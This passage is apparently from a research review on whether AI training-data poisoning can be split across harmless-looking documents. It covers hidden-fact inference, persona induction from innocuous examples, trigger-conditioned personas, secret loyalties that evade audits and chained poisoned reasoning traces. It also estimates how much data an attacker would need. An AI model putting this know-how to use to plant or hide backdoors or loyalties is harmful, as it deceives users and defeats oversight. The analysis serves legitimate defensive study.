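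The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because these questions call for deduction from stated facts, while the five tasks call for induction from many observations. The celebrity test may even support the idea that models infer the city during training, since it shows how badly a model can use memorised sentences when a question asks about their content in a new way. Yet in the functions task, models trained only to go from input to output could also go from output to input. *Connecting the Dots* offers the explanation that the model recognises a function it already knows how to reverse. That wouldn't help with an invented celebrity, about whom the model has no prior knowledge.

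Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the whole training set and write out inferences that linked each document to the others. They added these inferences to the training data, and the fine-tuned model then often did better than one with the original documents in its prompt. A developer who did this with a poisoned dataset might get documents that state the hidden fact outright. Those documents would teach the model the fact more strongly, but a reviewer could also find the fact by reading them.

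It remains uncertain when the reasoning happens. In the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026), one of the researchers behind the five tasks, claims only that some of it could be said to take place during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data.

### What the tasks supply and a web corpus does not

In all five tasks, the model trained under conditions that an attacker posting on the web could not count on. Each dataset covered one narrow subject, with no other material mixed in, and its format varied only in wording or syntax. The model saw thousands of examples for each hidden city and more than a thousand for each coin. Four of the tasks also supplied names for the things to be inferred.

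In the cities experiment, every conversation in training and testing also began with an instruction explaining that the assistant worked for a GPS company that encodes cities with ID numbers. The model therefore only had to infer which real city each number stood for. Web documents about an unnamed company or a type of character would not include a hint that there was anything to identify.

The researchers also chose famous cities on purpose. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even if the data included distances to nearby places in Turkey. It could tell London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. A model's priors can thus override fairly precise evidence. In the same way, scattered hints about an obscure company might lead a model to favour a better-known company of the same kind.

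*Connecting the Dots* acknowledges most of this. Realistic data is more varied and full of irrelevant documents, which it says could make the inference harder, although the variety could also help. In 2024 the researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to show the ability in situations that matter for safety, because those would need much more complex reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both.

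### Using earlier facts to explain later examples

In the five tasks, the explanation for the data had to come from general knowledge, such as geography or arithmetic. In out-of-context abduction, the model instead uses facts from an earlier round of training. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits some observations, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained.

Imran and colleagues tested this with three fictitious chatbots: Pangolin, which speaks German; Axolotl, which favours vowels; and Albatross, which answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong. They wrote five questions and answers describing each chatbot, reworded these to make 300, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on the result. The training data described the behaviours but contained no examples of them. In the first experiment, the researchers put up to ten examples of one chatbot's answers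 in the prompt, left out its name, and asked the model what it was called and how it behaved.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin, the name of the German-speaking chatbot, 49% of the time with no examples and at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers. The next most common name, Axolotl, came up less than 1% of the time. The examples raised the odds of answering Pangolin from about 1 to 1 to at least 5 to 1. The shift is real but modest, because an ideal reader who knew that only one of the three chatbots speaks German would be almost certain. The examples did not lead GPT-4o to the right name for the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini showed no convincing sign that it could infer names from examples. The models were better at describing a chatbot's behaviour than at naming it, but the behaviour was visible in the prompt.

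The second experiment also moved the examples into training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o over seven rounds of 50 answers each, raising the share of words that begin with vowels from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. The model that had read the descriptions used such words half the time after four rounds, while an otherwise identical model that had not read them took all seven to reach that level.

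It is less clear that the first model learned faster because it had recognised itself as Axolotl. It gave its name as Axolotl more often after the first two rounds, but then less and less, and from the sixth round onwards it did so less often than before the first round. The researchers suggest it may have been forgetting its earlier training. The model may instead have learned faster because reading about a behaviour makes it easier to learn, whether or not the model draws any conclusion about who it is.

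Abduction would let an attacker use some documents to describe a character and others to give unlabelled examples of what it does. But the descriptions in this experiment stated the behaviour openly. With a harmful behaviour in place of German, those documents would fail the first test of a distributed poison.

### Newer models and more natural text

Later work has only partly reproduced the early results. Wang and colleagues could reproduce the city and function results on Gemma 3 12B only by training a single, well-chosen layer. They think training fewer weights probably helps by making the model less likely to overfit, or learn the training examples too closely. The need to train a particular layer is a problem for an attacker, who normally can't choose which layers the victim trains. It also suggests that the success with GPT-3.5 depended partly on OpenAI's fine-tuning procedure, whose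 details the company has not published.

Little independent work exists on the question. Evans's primer lists four papers on this kind of inductive reasoning, all of which fine-tuned existing models. Evans is an author of three, and the fourth is the work on Gemma. Some of the other studies concern rules of behaviour rather than outside facts. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a model that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, could state that the code it writes is insecure. The list leaves out some related experiments, such as Mehri and Schütze's tests of hidden rules in 11 models, but those also used short, uniform training examples.

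Ordinary conversation can convey an unstated fact with far fewer examples. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which the assistant gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appeared. When later asked to give hints about a word of its choice, the model tended to choose the secret word. The researchers trained a second model on 500 personal questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a user of one gender. On new questions where the right answer depended on gender, this model did about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the user's gender. The researchers also added ten times as much unrelated chat to each training set.

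The text is more natural than lists of distances, but the evidence in it is also much stronger. The researchers had checked that the hints were sufficient to identify the word, and a single answer that assumes a female user can reveal the user's gender. So although the text didn't state the facts, the evidence for them wasn't scattered. The experiment also shows that a model can act on such a fact while denying that it knows it. Cywiński and colleagues trained the denial separately, with examples of the assistant refusing to reveal the secret, so it did not arise from the inference.

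Other experiments test deduction, in which a model must combine facts from separate training examples. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained models on relations such as a < b and b < c, then asked about a and c. Performance varied with the complexity of the task. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes an attack of this type on models that reason in writing before they answer. One training sample treats problem 1 as equivalent to problem 2, another treats problem 2 as equivalent to problem 3, and the attacker hopes that the model will confuse problem 1 with problem 3. The models often corrected the inconsistency partway through their reasoning and returned to a sound argument. A selective set of true facts is harder to catch this way than a false link between problems, because it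 contains no contradiction.

No study appears to have directly tested whether a model infers hidden facts from ordinary web text during pretraining. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to keep knowledge out of a model. *Connecting the Dots* was motivated by the worry that a developer could delete every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to certain hazardous biology topics. The filtered models lacked the knowledge the researchers were trying to remove, and did not recover it from the remaining text.

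This is weak evidence against inference from scattered hints, because the filter probably removed most of the hints too. The stricter version dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a long list, about 8% of the pretraining data. The models were also small. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer half the questions on a four-way multiple-choice test of the subject, so even the model trained on the relevant documents had learned the subject only moderately well.

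## How harmless examples can change a model's persona

An answer is evidence about both its subject and the person who gave it. Someone who calls a hawk by a name that went out of use in the nineteenth century reveals more about themselves than about hawks. When a model trains on answers, the speaker is the assistant, the character the model will later play for users. A model that can infer which city lies at certain distances from Sydney might also infer what kind of speaker would give certain answers, and then behave like that speaker on other subjects.

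Suppose every training example asks for the name of a bird and gives an outdated one. The model could learn to use old names only for birds, or it could learn to answer everything as a speaker from the nineteenth century. Both fit the data equally well. Because the examples contain no questions about medicine or politics, training doesn't correct a model that takes on the whole persona.

*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Bayesian choice between a broad concept, such as a historical figure, and narrow patches that each change the answer to one question. The broad concept has the advantage when the answers are varied. A single habit can explain any number of bird names, but answers about a person's birthplace, taste in music and daily routine have little in common except that they describe the same person.

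### Bird names and biographical facts

The two best-known examples come from a paper that Betley and colleagues published in December 2025, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes both. In one, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on requests to name a bird, answered with 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

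The test questions were unrelated to birds. They included which inventions will most change everyday life over the next twenty years and which diseases the user should worry about.

The other experiment used only 90 question-and-answer examples about Adolf Hitler's life, each true, harmless and not enough on its own to identify him. A model trained on them took on his persona and gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues also mixed the 90 examples with 3,000 benign ones that the model itself had written. A model trained on this mix took on the persona only when a trigger was present, while a model trained on the 90 examples alone also did so without the trigger.

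This is closer to a distributed poison than anything in the experiments on cities and coins, and it passes all three tests if the reviewer sees one example at a time. But someone who read a few dozen in a row would probably recognise the subject.

### Attempts to reproduce them

Berczi and colleagues repeated the biographical experiment on GPT-4.1. After two passes through the 90 facts, the model identified itself as Hitler in 71% of answers to questions about its identity, rising to 99% after five passes. In a version with a trigger, where special tags surrounded the biographical examples, the rate reached 60%.

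The researchers then tried to remove the persona by putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt, such as one explaining that an AI has no body and so wears no glasses. After two passes of training, this recovered 68% of the loss in alignment, scored by how harmless and decent the answers were. After five passes, it recovered only 14%. In the version with the trigger, assistant answers inside the tags removed the persona completely, but similar answers without the tags made it appear more often, raising its rate from 60% to 72%. Someone who tries to correct a hidden persona without knowing its trigger could therefore leave it intact or even strengthen it, though this experiment tested corrections in the prompt and not further training.

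The bird-name result has been harder to reproduce. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on 600 examples with the outdated names, adding the user name Michael to each request. At most 10% of the answers to Michael showed the nineteenth-century persona. Oddly, the persona appeared much more often when they mixed in examples with modern bird names.

Even the low figure may be too high, because the AI judge that scored the answers was lenient. A human rater blindly checked 220 answers from other runs in the same experiment, all of which the judge had counted as nineteenth-century, and found a coherent persona in 55.5%. Many of the rest had only scraps of old-fashioned language. A stricter rater checked 40 of the 220 and found a coherent persona in 27.5%, compared with the first rater's 47.5% on the same 40.

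The weak result agrees with what Betley and colleagues had reported for open-weight models, so it doesn't contradict their main finding. But the evidence for the strong effect comes only from fine-tuning GPT-4.1, and neither group of researchers repeated that run.

Small open models can still acquire a nineteenth-century persona from other data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. Each dataset had about 150 requests and answers. In the most productive methods, a program repeatedly proposed or rewrote data, estimated its effect on a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model, and refined what worked. The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including answering as if from the nineteenth century.

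The researchers then trained five other models on every dataset. The behaviour rose significantly in all five models for 72% of the datasets, and for 85% of those for the nineteenth-century persona. Machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 datasets and, in 63% of trials, correctly picked a behaviour that the data caused. Guessing would have been right in 50% of trials.

This suggests that the bird-name result was not a rare accident. However, the effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same datasets again. An attacker would also face a trade-off, because effects that auditors missed were less likely to carry over to other models. A dataset's effect carried over to all five other models 84% of the time when all three AI auditors predicted it correctly, but 53% of the time when all three missed it.

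### Does the model learn about a speaker?

A model could change its behaviour broadly without inferring anything about a speaker, so the best evidence that the speaker matters comes from experiments that keep the text the same and change only who seems to have written it, or why.

One such experiment concerns emergent misalignment, the general misbehaviour that training on insecure code can cause. After training on 6,000 examples of such code, a model may praise dictators and recommend crimes. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappears if the same code is framed as material for a security course. A programmer who writes a vulnerability for a security class probably doesn't have the bad intentions of one who slips it into a customer's product.

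In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar using only harmless text. They fine-tuned ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The speaker in each training set believed they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or believed the opposite of one of these. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

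The researchers tested the models on a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief. On parts of the questionnaire unlike the training data, such as how the speaker copes with problems or explains events, the models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 16.7%. Training on neutral replies to the same events didn't have this effect. The belief also affected the models' behavior. When asked factual questions they could answer, models with the "incapable" training said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief.

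Wu and colleagues then presented the same sentences in four ways. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the trained belief on the parts of the questionnaire that were unlike the training data.

| Who the sentences belong to | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, as its own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person, as reported thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
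| The model, as entries in a thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Nobody in particular, as worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Models learned the sentences about as well in every format, and Qwen3-8B learned the worksheets best of all, yet the belief spread most when the sentences were the model's own replies. An attacker would therefore have more reason to use fine-tuning conversations than web pages about somebody else. Web pages might still have some effect, since even the worksheets kept at least half of it.

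The researchers also rated how easily a reader could infer the belief from each training sentence, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on only the harder half. The overall shift was 4.3 points smaller, but relative to how much the model had learned, the belief spread just as readily beyond the training material. Still, the evidence wasn't very scattered, because a single reply often revealed the belief. Clinicians who didn't know the intended beliefs identified the right one for 79.5% of the questionnaire's replies.

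The assistant can even pick up traits from characters in stories it writes. In one experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another with a task. The helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets and never said whether they enjoyed the work, but the narration hinted at how they felt through their posture and movements. Two AI judges removed any story that stated the helper's preference.

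Before training, the assistant chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 36% of the time. This rose to 66% after training on stories about people who liked spreadsheets, and fell to 16% after stories about people who disliked them. After neutral stories, it was 43%. The preference also extended to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned.

Some characters influenced the model more than others. In a mixture of stories, helpful characters talked about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. In later chats, the assistant copied the helpful characters about 50% of the time and the dismissive ones about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it switched to crows, which shows that the model had learned both habits and linked each one to a type of person.

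With these stories, the assistant took on traits from people who resembled it, but it still identified as an AI and behaved normally in most respects. This complicates the simple account in which the model adopts a different identity. An attacker might therefore not have to replace the assistant with a new character. It could be enough to show helpful, polite people who have the desired trait.

Researchers have also looked for the persona in the model's activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in these activations that are common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data and exist before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no bad training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*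 (2025) similarly reports a "toxic persona" feature that becomes active after training on incorrect answers in many different fields.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters, and that some of the misbehaviour comes from that damage rather than from a switch to a darker character. If so, harmless fragments may change the model less than harmful data does, because they might shift its character without doing the same damage.

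This kind of change is also hard to measure. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes Qwen3-4B models that appeared misaligned on the usual test after fine-tuning on ordinary, benign datasets. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the test had counted several types of response as misaligned that didn't show a broad change of character.

### What makes a change broad or narrow

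Zhao and colleagues proposed the Persona Hierarchy Model to explain why some behaviours stay tied to one system prompt. The model assumes that the default assistant persona influences every other persona a language model can adopt. Training that changes the default persona should then affect behaviour under every prompt, while training under an unusual prompt may change only the persona tied to that prompt. They define narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A narrowness of zero means that the behaviour is as common under the training prompt as it is, on average, under the others.

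The link they found between narrowness and distance from the default persona was only a correlation, so they tried to change the distance directly. They took an unusual prompt, such as one for a playful mentor, and trained the model to continue 8,000 web texts under that prompt as it would have done by default. When they later taught the model a new behaviour under the same prompt, that behaviour spread more widely in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour. For reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero under the mentor prompt.

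Earlier training on a different behaviour could have a similar effect. After a model had learned to mention goblins under its default prompt, the narrowness of the flattery it learned under other prompts fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. How far a poison spreads may therefore depend on unrelated training that an outsider can't see.

A model's developer can partly limit how far a trained behavior spreads to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" while penalizing changes to their answers under the default prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty reduced the average share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the share under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61%. The same method might confine a poisoned persona, but it would also confine desirable changes.

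These experiments used fixed system prompts. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their model applies when the context is implied by a document or a longer conversation, as it is in web documents. They also use distance to rank prompts, not to predict precisely how far a behaviour will spread.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the original model's activations to measure how far test questions are from the training questions. In all 12 settings, misbehaviour was less common on more distant questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. An attacker who wants a persona to appear in conversations about politics may therefore need fragments closer to politics than bird names are.

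In the experiments on the persona subspace, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. If harmless fragments behave the same way, scattering them across domains would strengthen the persona as well as hide it, but nobody has tested this.

### Predicting the spread from one subject to another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a simple relationship between how often a trait appears on the training subject and how often it appears elsewhere. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. The unsafe models learned from questions on one subject, such as medicine, and then answered questions on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line:

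Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 98% becomes 2. The intercept α and the slope β depend on the pair of subjects. If α were −0.8 and β were 0.6, values chosen only for illustration, a trait that appears in 50% of answers on the training subject would appear in about 21% of answers on the other. Raising the first rate to 84% would raise the second to about 42%.

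Different models and training settings mostly moved results along the same line. In each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted to all five models together explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). The usual ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as penalising large weights, barely changed the slope. They reduced the spread of a trait mainly by making the model learn less of it.

Predictions for a new model were less reliable. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. For example, when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

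Training only some of the layers changed the slope for unsafe advice. The slope from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs was 0.63 when the researchers trained just the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained just the last three. Training the later layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons across models and subjects. A developer could train only the later layers to teach a model about one subject with less effect on others. But flattery appeared about as often on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained.

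Nobody knows whether a harmless-looking poison would behave more like unsafe advice or flattery. The formula also requires a rate for the same trait on the training subject. In these experiments the training answers showed the trait openly, but an outdated bird name is only a clue to the nineteenth-century persona, so there is no obvious rate to use.

### From fine-tuning to poisoning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, usually on small datasets in which most or all of the examples suggest the same persona. It therefore applies much more closely to someone who supplies fine-tuning data than to someone who posts on the web, whose documents would make up a tiny share of the pretraining data and would come before all of the post-training that shapes the assistant.

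Many of the broadest changes also come from text that a reviewer would reject. Insecure code, dangerous medical advice and excessive flattery show the unwanted trait in every example, so they don't meet the criteria for a distributed poison. Among the experiments with harmless examples, those using bird names and biographical facts rely on weak evidence, and their effects vary greatly between models and characters. First-person reactions and stories about spreadsheets have worked in several models, but each text hints fairly strongly at the trait.

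The choice of character may limit an attacker more than the choice of text. Berczi and colleagues put biographical facts about Hitler in the prompt, without fine-tuning, and Llama 3.3 70B switched to his persona after about six facts. Facts about Lincoln, Roosevelt and Washington produced answers related to those presidents 40% to 60% of the time, but up to 90 bird names, German cities or Israeli dishes produced essentially no change. The researchers conclude that the prompt has to point to a coherent character that was common in the pretraining data.

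That conclusion doesn't fully apply to fine-tuning, which did produce a persona from bird names in GPT-4.1. Berczi and colleagues also accept that models in the prompt experiments are largely role-playing in response to cues that the user wants a particular character. Their early results suggest this is less true after fine-tuning.

Even so, the successful cases use characters that a model could already have learned from ordinary text: a famous dictator, a person from the nineteenth century, and someone who feels incapable. An assistant that secretly serves a particular company is a less familiar character, and the model would have to learn which company to serve as well as how to speak.

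## Which aims can be split into harmless pieces

An attacker can divide the identity of a city into thousands of distances, and a model may put it back together. An allegiance is harder to divide, because it isn't obvious what would count as harmless evidence for one. No published work offers a general test of which aims can be split like this, but the experiments so far suggest four conditions:

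- The model already has a concept for the aim.
- Each piece carries some evidence for it.
- No more ordinary explanation fits the pieces equally well.
- Learning the latent leads the model to act, and not only to know something.

### What the conditions rule out

GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul, and Mehri and Schütze found that models build best on distinctions they already represent clearly. If the model has no concept for an aim, such as loyalty to an obscure firm, the attacker first needs documents that explain it, and those documents would reveal more.

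The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. In the parity task, most documents on their own gave no information about any single hidden value. Such documents are useful only in combination with certain others, and documents posted on the web may reach the training data without those others.

The third condition is that the documents favour the attacker's latent over rival explanations. Even a thousand documents showing that something unusual is going on can fail to do this if a more mundane explanation predicts them equally well. This doesn't matter if the mundane explanation would also make the model behave as the attacker wants.

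The fourth condition distinguishes a model that behaves like a loyal agent from one that can only describe such an agent. A fact changes what a model does only when a question calls for it, whereas a persona consists of behaviour. The form of the documents matters even for personas. In the experiment with first-person reactions, models took on a belief more fully from their own replies than from the same sentences presented as another person's thoughts, and most web documents are about other people.

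An aim that meets all four conditions could still fail, because the pieces might be too rare in a large corpus to affect the model, or a filter might remove them.

### Six targets

The entries below are judgements drawn from separate experiments, since no study has compared these targets directly.

| Target | Existing concept | Evidence in each piece | No ordinary rival | Leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
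| A fact, such as which city a code name stands for | Yes, if the city is famous | Yes | Usually holds, given enough pieces | Only when a question calls for it |
| A familiar persona | Yes | Yes | Holds if the pieces are varied | Yes, after fine-tuning |
| A mild preference between two companies | Yes, if both are well known | Yes | Fails, at little cost to the attacker | Probably, in recommendations |
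| Allegiance to a named party | Yes, if the party is well known | Weak | Fails | Unproven |
| A rule that holds only under a condition | Depends on the condition | Only if the piece bears on the condition | Fails without contrasting examples | Yes, in situations close to the training data |
| A plan of several steps | For the steps, seldom for the plan | For one step at most | Fails | Poorly, in the closest experiment |

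Among aims that serve somebody's interests, a mild preference is the best suited to splitting. A model trained on a one-sided selection of true facts about two companies might conclude that one company's products are better, that most people think so, or that an assistant ought to recommend them. All of these conclusions lead to similar advice, so the attacker doesn't need to rule any of them out. The experiment by Graf and colleagues doesn't show whether this works, because each of its texts already contained the preference.

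Such a preference has limited value, though. Learning to rate one company as better would not by itself teach a model to hide that rating, and the model might change its advice when a user presents contrary evidence. The strength of the preference would also be hard to control, as the coin task suggested.

To teach a conditional rule, some documents have to connect the condition with the behaviour, and others have to show ordinary behaviour when the condition is absent. Without the second kind, a rule that always applies would fit the data just as well. There may be an exception when the model can infer the rule from its earlier training. Banerjee and Aarne point to work on "inductive backdoors", in which neither the trigger nor the behaviour has to appear in the training data. This presumably requires that the model already associates the trigger with the behaviour, which it would not do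 for an arbitrary rule chosen by an attacker.

### The enthusiast and the agent

Documents that show a fondness for a country's food, history and firms fit an enthusiast as well as they fit an agent of its government, so adding more of them doesn't make the agent more likely. By Bayes' rule, each document multiplies the odds that the writer is an agent rather than an enthusiast by the probability that an agent would write it, divided by the probability that an enthusiast would. Suppose enthusiasts are a thousand times as common as agents in the text a model has learned from, and both are equally likely to write each document. Every ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 against the agent however many documents are added. The documents may make the model certain that the writer loves the country, but they give it no evidence that the writer serves the government.

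To bring the odds to even, the attacker needs documents that an agent is more likely to write than an enthusiast. If each were 1.1 times as likely, 73 would be enough, but even that many may be hard to find. An agent differs from an enthusiast by putting the principal's interests ahead of the user's and hiding that it does so. A document that shows an assistant favoring the principal over the user might not pass review. If the agent hides this successfully, anyone could have written the document. Open praise may even be evidence that the writer is not a secret agent, since an agent has a reason to avoid it.

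Real training follows this calculation only loosely, so a model might still become loyal from weak evidence, but an attacker couldn't rely on that.

*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* sketches an untested example with the same difficulty, in which someone might break an extreme immigration policy into milder claims that each sound reasonable. Many people accept claims like these but reject the policy, so there is no particular reason to expect a model that learned all of them to adopt it.

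One known method can produce the enthusiast. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a model told to love the United Kingdom wrote short answers to general requests. The researchers removed every explicit reference to the country and trained other models on the rest. Those models also became fond of the UK and would, for example, name it as their favourite country. As the post points out, this is far from working out how to advance British interests, judging the risk of discovery and passing the loyalty on to later models. The method also works more like subliminal learning than inference from evidence, because nobody has identified what in the answers transmits the fondness.

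### How much data a trained loyalty has needed

Researchers have given models narrow loyalties by training them on data that showed the behaviour openly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on, and the assistant encouraged the user. In others, the user held no such views, or a different politician stood to benefit, and the assistant refused.

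All three models then showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations designed to bring it out. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor into the 7-billion-weight model, with one fixed sentence as the trigger and another as the response. It worked every time after 896 examples. They attribute the difference to a loyalty being more complex. However, the simple backdoor was still imprecise after about 1,000 examples, when the model also gave the response to 21% of inputs without the trigger. That rate took until 16,000 examples to fall to 1%. Much of the data for a loyalty may likewise go into teaching the model when not to act.

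Another of their experiments supports this. They trained a 7-billion-weight model only on the conversations in which the assistant encouraged the user. The model showed the loyalty slightly more often than before, in 77% of the conversations designed to trigger it. But it also showed it in 22% of conversations with users who lacked the extreme views, and in 19% of those about other politicians. (The AI judge overcounted, and the second figure is probably nearer 13%.) The misplaced support went mainly to politicians who resembled the intended one, so the model seems to have learned loyalty to a type of politician.

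This illustrates the third condition. The examples fit "support politicians like this one" as well as "support this one", and only the refusals distinguished the two. An attacker who scatters evidence for an allegiance would need some evidence that makes the same distinction. A single refusal looks harmless, but if the refusals covered every politician except one, anyone who compared them would notice the allegiance.

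The trained loyalty also became less reliable in less familiar conversations. When an automated tester that knew both the politician and the condition improvised conversations, each of the three models showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its 20 attempts. These rates are hard to interpret because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts before any training.

None of these conversations would pass as harmless fragments, since an assistant that encourages political violence is easy to spot. The figures therefore measure how much explicit data it took to instil one loyalty in one set-up. Harmless documents carry weaker evidence, so an attacker would presumably need more of them, if they worked at all.

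*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that training a model to have a secret loyalty takes much more data than training in a backdoor, but a commenter on the post strongly disagrees. The commenter argues that a large model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave. One sentence in a prompt is enough to make the model play that role, the commenter says, so training would only have to attach the role to a cue. The post's author accepts that the model has this knowledge, but thinks the hard part is creating a stable disposition to pursue the party's interests in situations that look nothing like the training data.

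The commenter's example shows that the first condition is easy to meet for a famous party. It doesn't show how to meet the third, because its prompt states the loyalty outright, which poison spread across harmless documents can't do.

### Rules split into links

*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* reports the experiment closest to a plan split across documents. The researchers used four maths problems that look alike but are not equivalent, although the first two often have the same answer. The task in each is to find the last three digits of a factorial or of a product of Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers. The researchers joined the problems into a chain with three false links.

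Each poisoned example taught one link between two problems. Its reasoning trace, the written steps before the answer, began with one problem, followed by a claim that it was equivalent to the next and a solution to that one instead. The question and final answer were correct. The researchers added these examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model would have to join the links itself to get from the first problem to the fourth.

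With 70 examples for each link, about 17% of the training data, the model learned the single links well and followed them in 70% to 80% of its reasoning traces on new numbers. But it went from the first problem to the third in only 3% of traces and never completed the chain. In a run with 30 examples per link, it completed the chain in 3 of 100 attempts. Final answers were much less affected than the reasoning. With 70 examples per link, 14% of them were about the wrong problem.

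If the links had worked independently, the model would have completed the chain about 44% of the time (0.80 × 0.79 × 0.70). But while the model moved from the second problem to the third in 79% of cases when a user asked the second problem, it did so in only about 4% when it had reached the second problem from the first. Every training example contained exactly one switch, so the model may have learned to switch once and then stop. An attacker who taught the steps of a plan separately could likewise find that the model doesn't carry them out in sequence.

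The researchers give two reasons for the weak effect on answers. One is that the model sometimes noticed that the problems weren't equivalent and corrected itself. But they saw it openly debate the discrepancy only 17 times in 680 traces, so self-correction can explain only a small part of the result.

The other reason is that a model's written reasoning doesn't fully determine its answer. After the special token that separates the reasoning from the answer, the model usually returned to the original problem. The training data encouraged this by pairing diverted reasoning with correct answers. When the researchers gave the last link wrong answers as well, the model answered wrongly there 84% of the time, but this didn't carry over to the other two links.

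Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about a distributed poison. The task was unusually hard because the links contradicted mathematics that the model already knew. The researchers contrast this with experiments like the hidden cities, where all the evidence bears on one coherent question. A plan whose steps fit together might work better. But the same odd string of characters marked each switch in the poisoned examples, which made the task easier. Without that string, the share of diverted traces fell from 64% to 50%. Anyone who found one example could also use the string to search for the others.

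The pieces were also not entirely innocent, since each contained a clear mathematical error. The error is easy to miss, though, in a long trace full of detours. When asked to flag illogical examples in a second set of problems, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 63.8% of the poisoned ones but also 43.9% of the clean ones.

### Reasoning that carries over to other tasks

A different design has a much stronger effect on answers. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) started from the same public dataset of 1,000 reasoning examples. In ten of them, all organic chemistry problems, they added material on another topic to the reasoning, such as praise for an invented textbook. They left the questions and correct answers unchanged. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on the dataset, they asked it 100 questions of a kind that the dataset didn't contain, such as which books to study.

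| Changed examples | Behaviour on the new task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Recommends the invented chemistry textbook | 79% |
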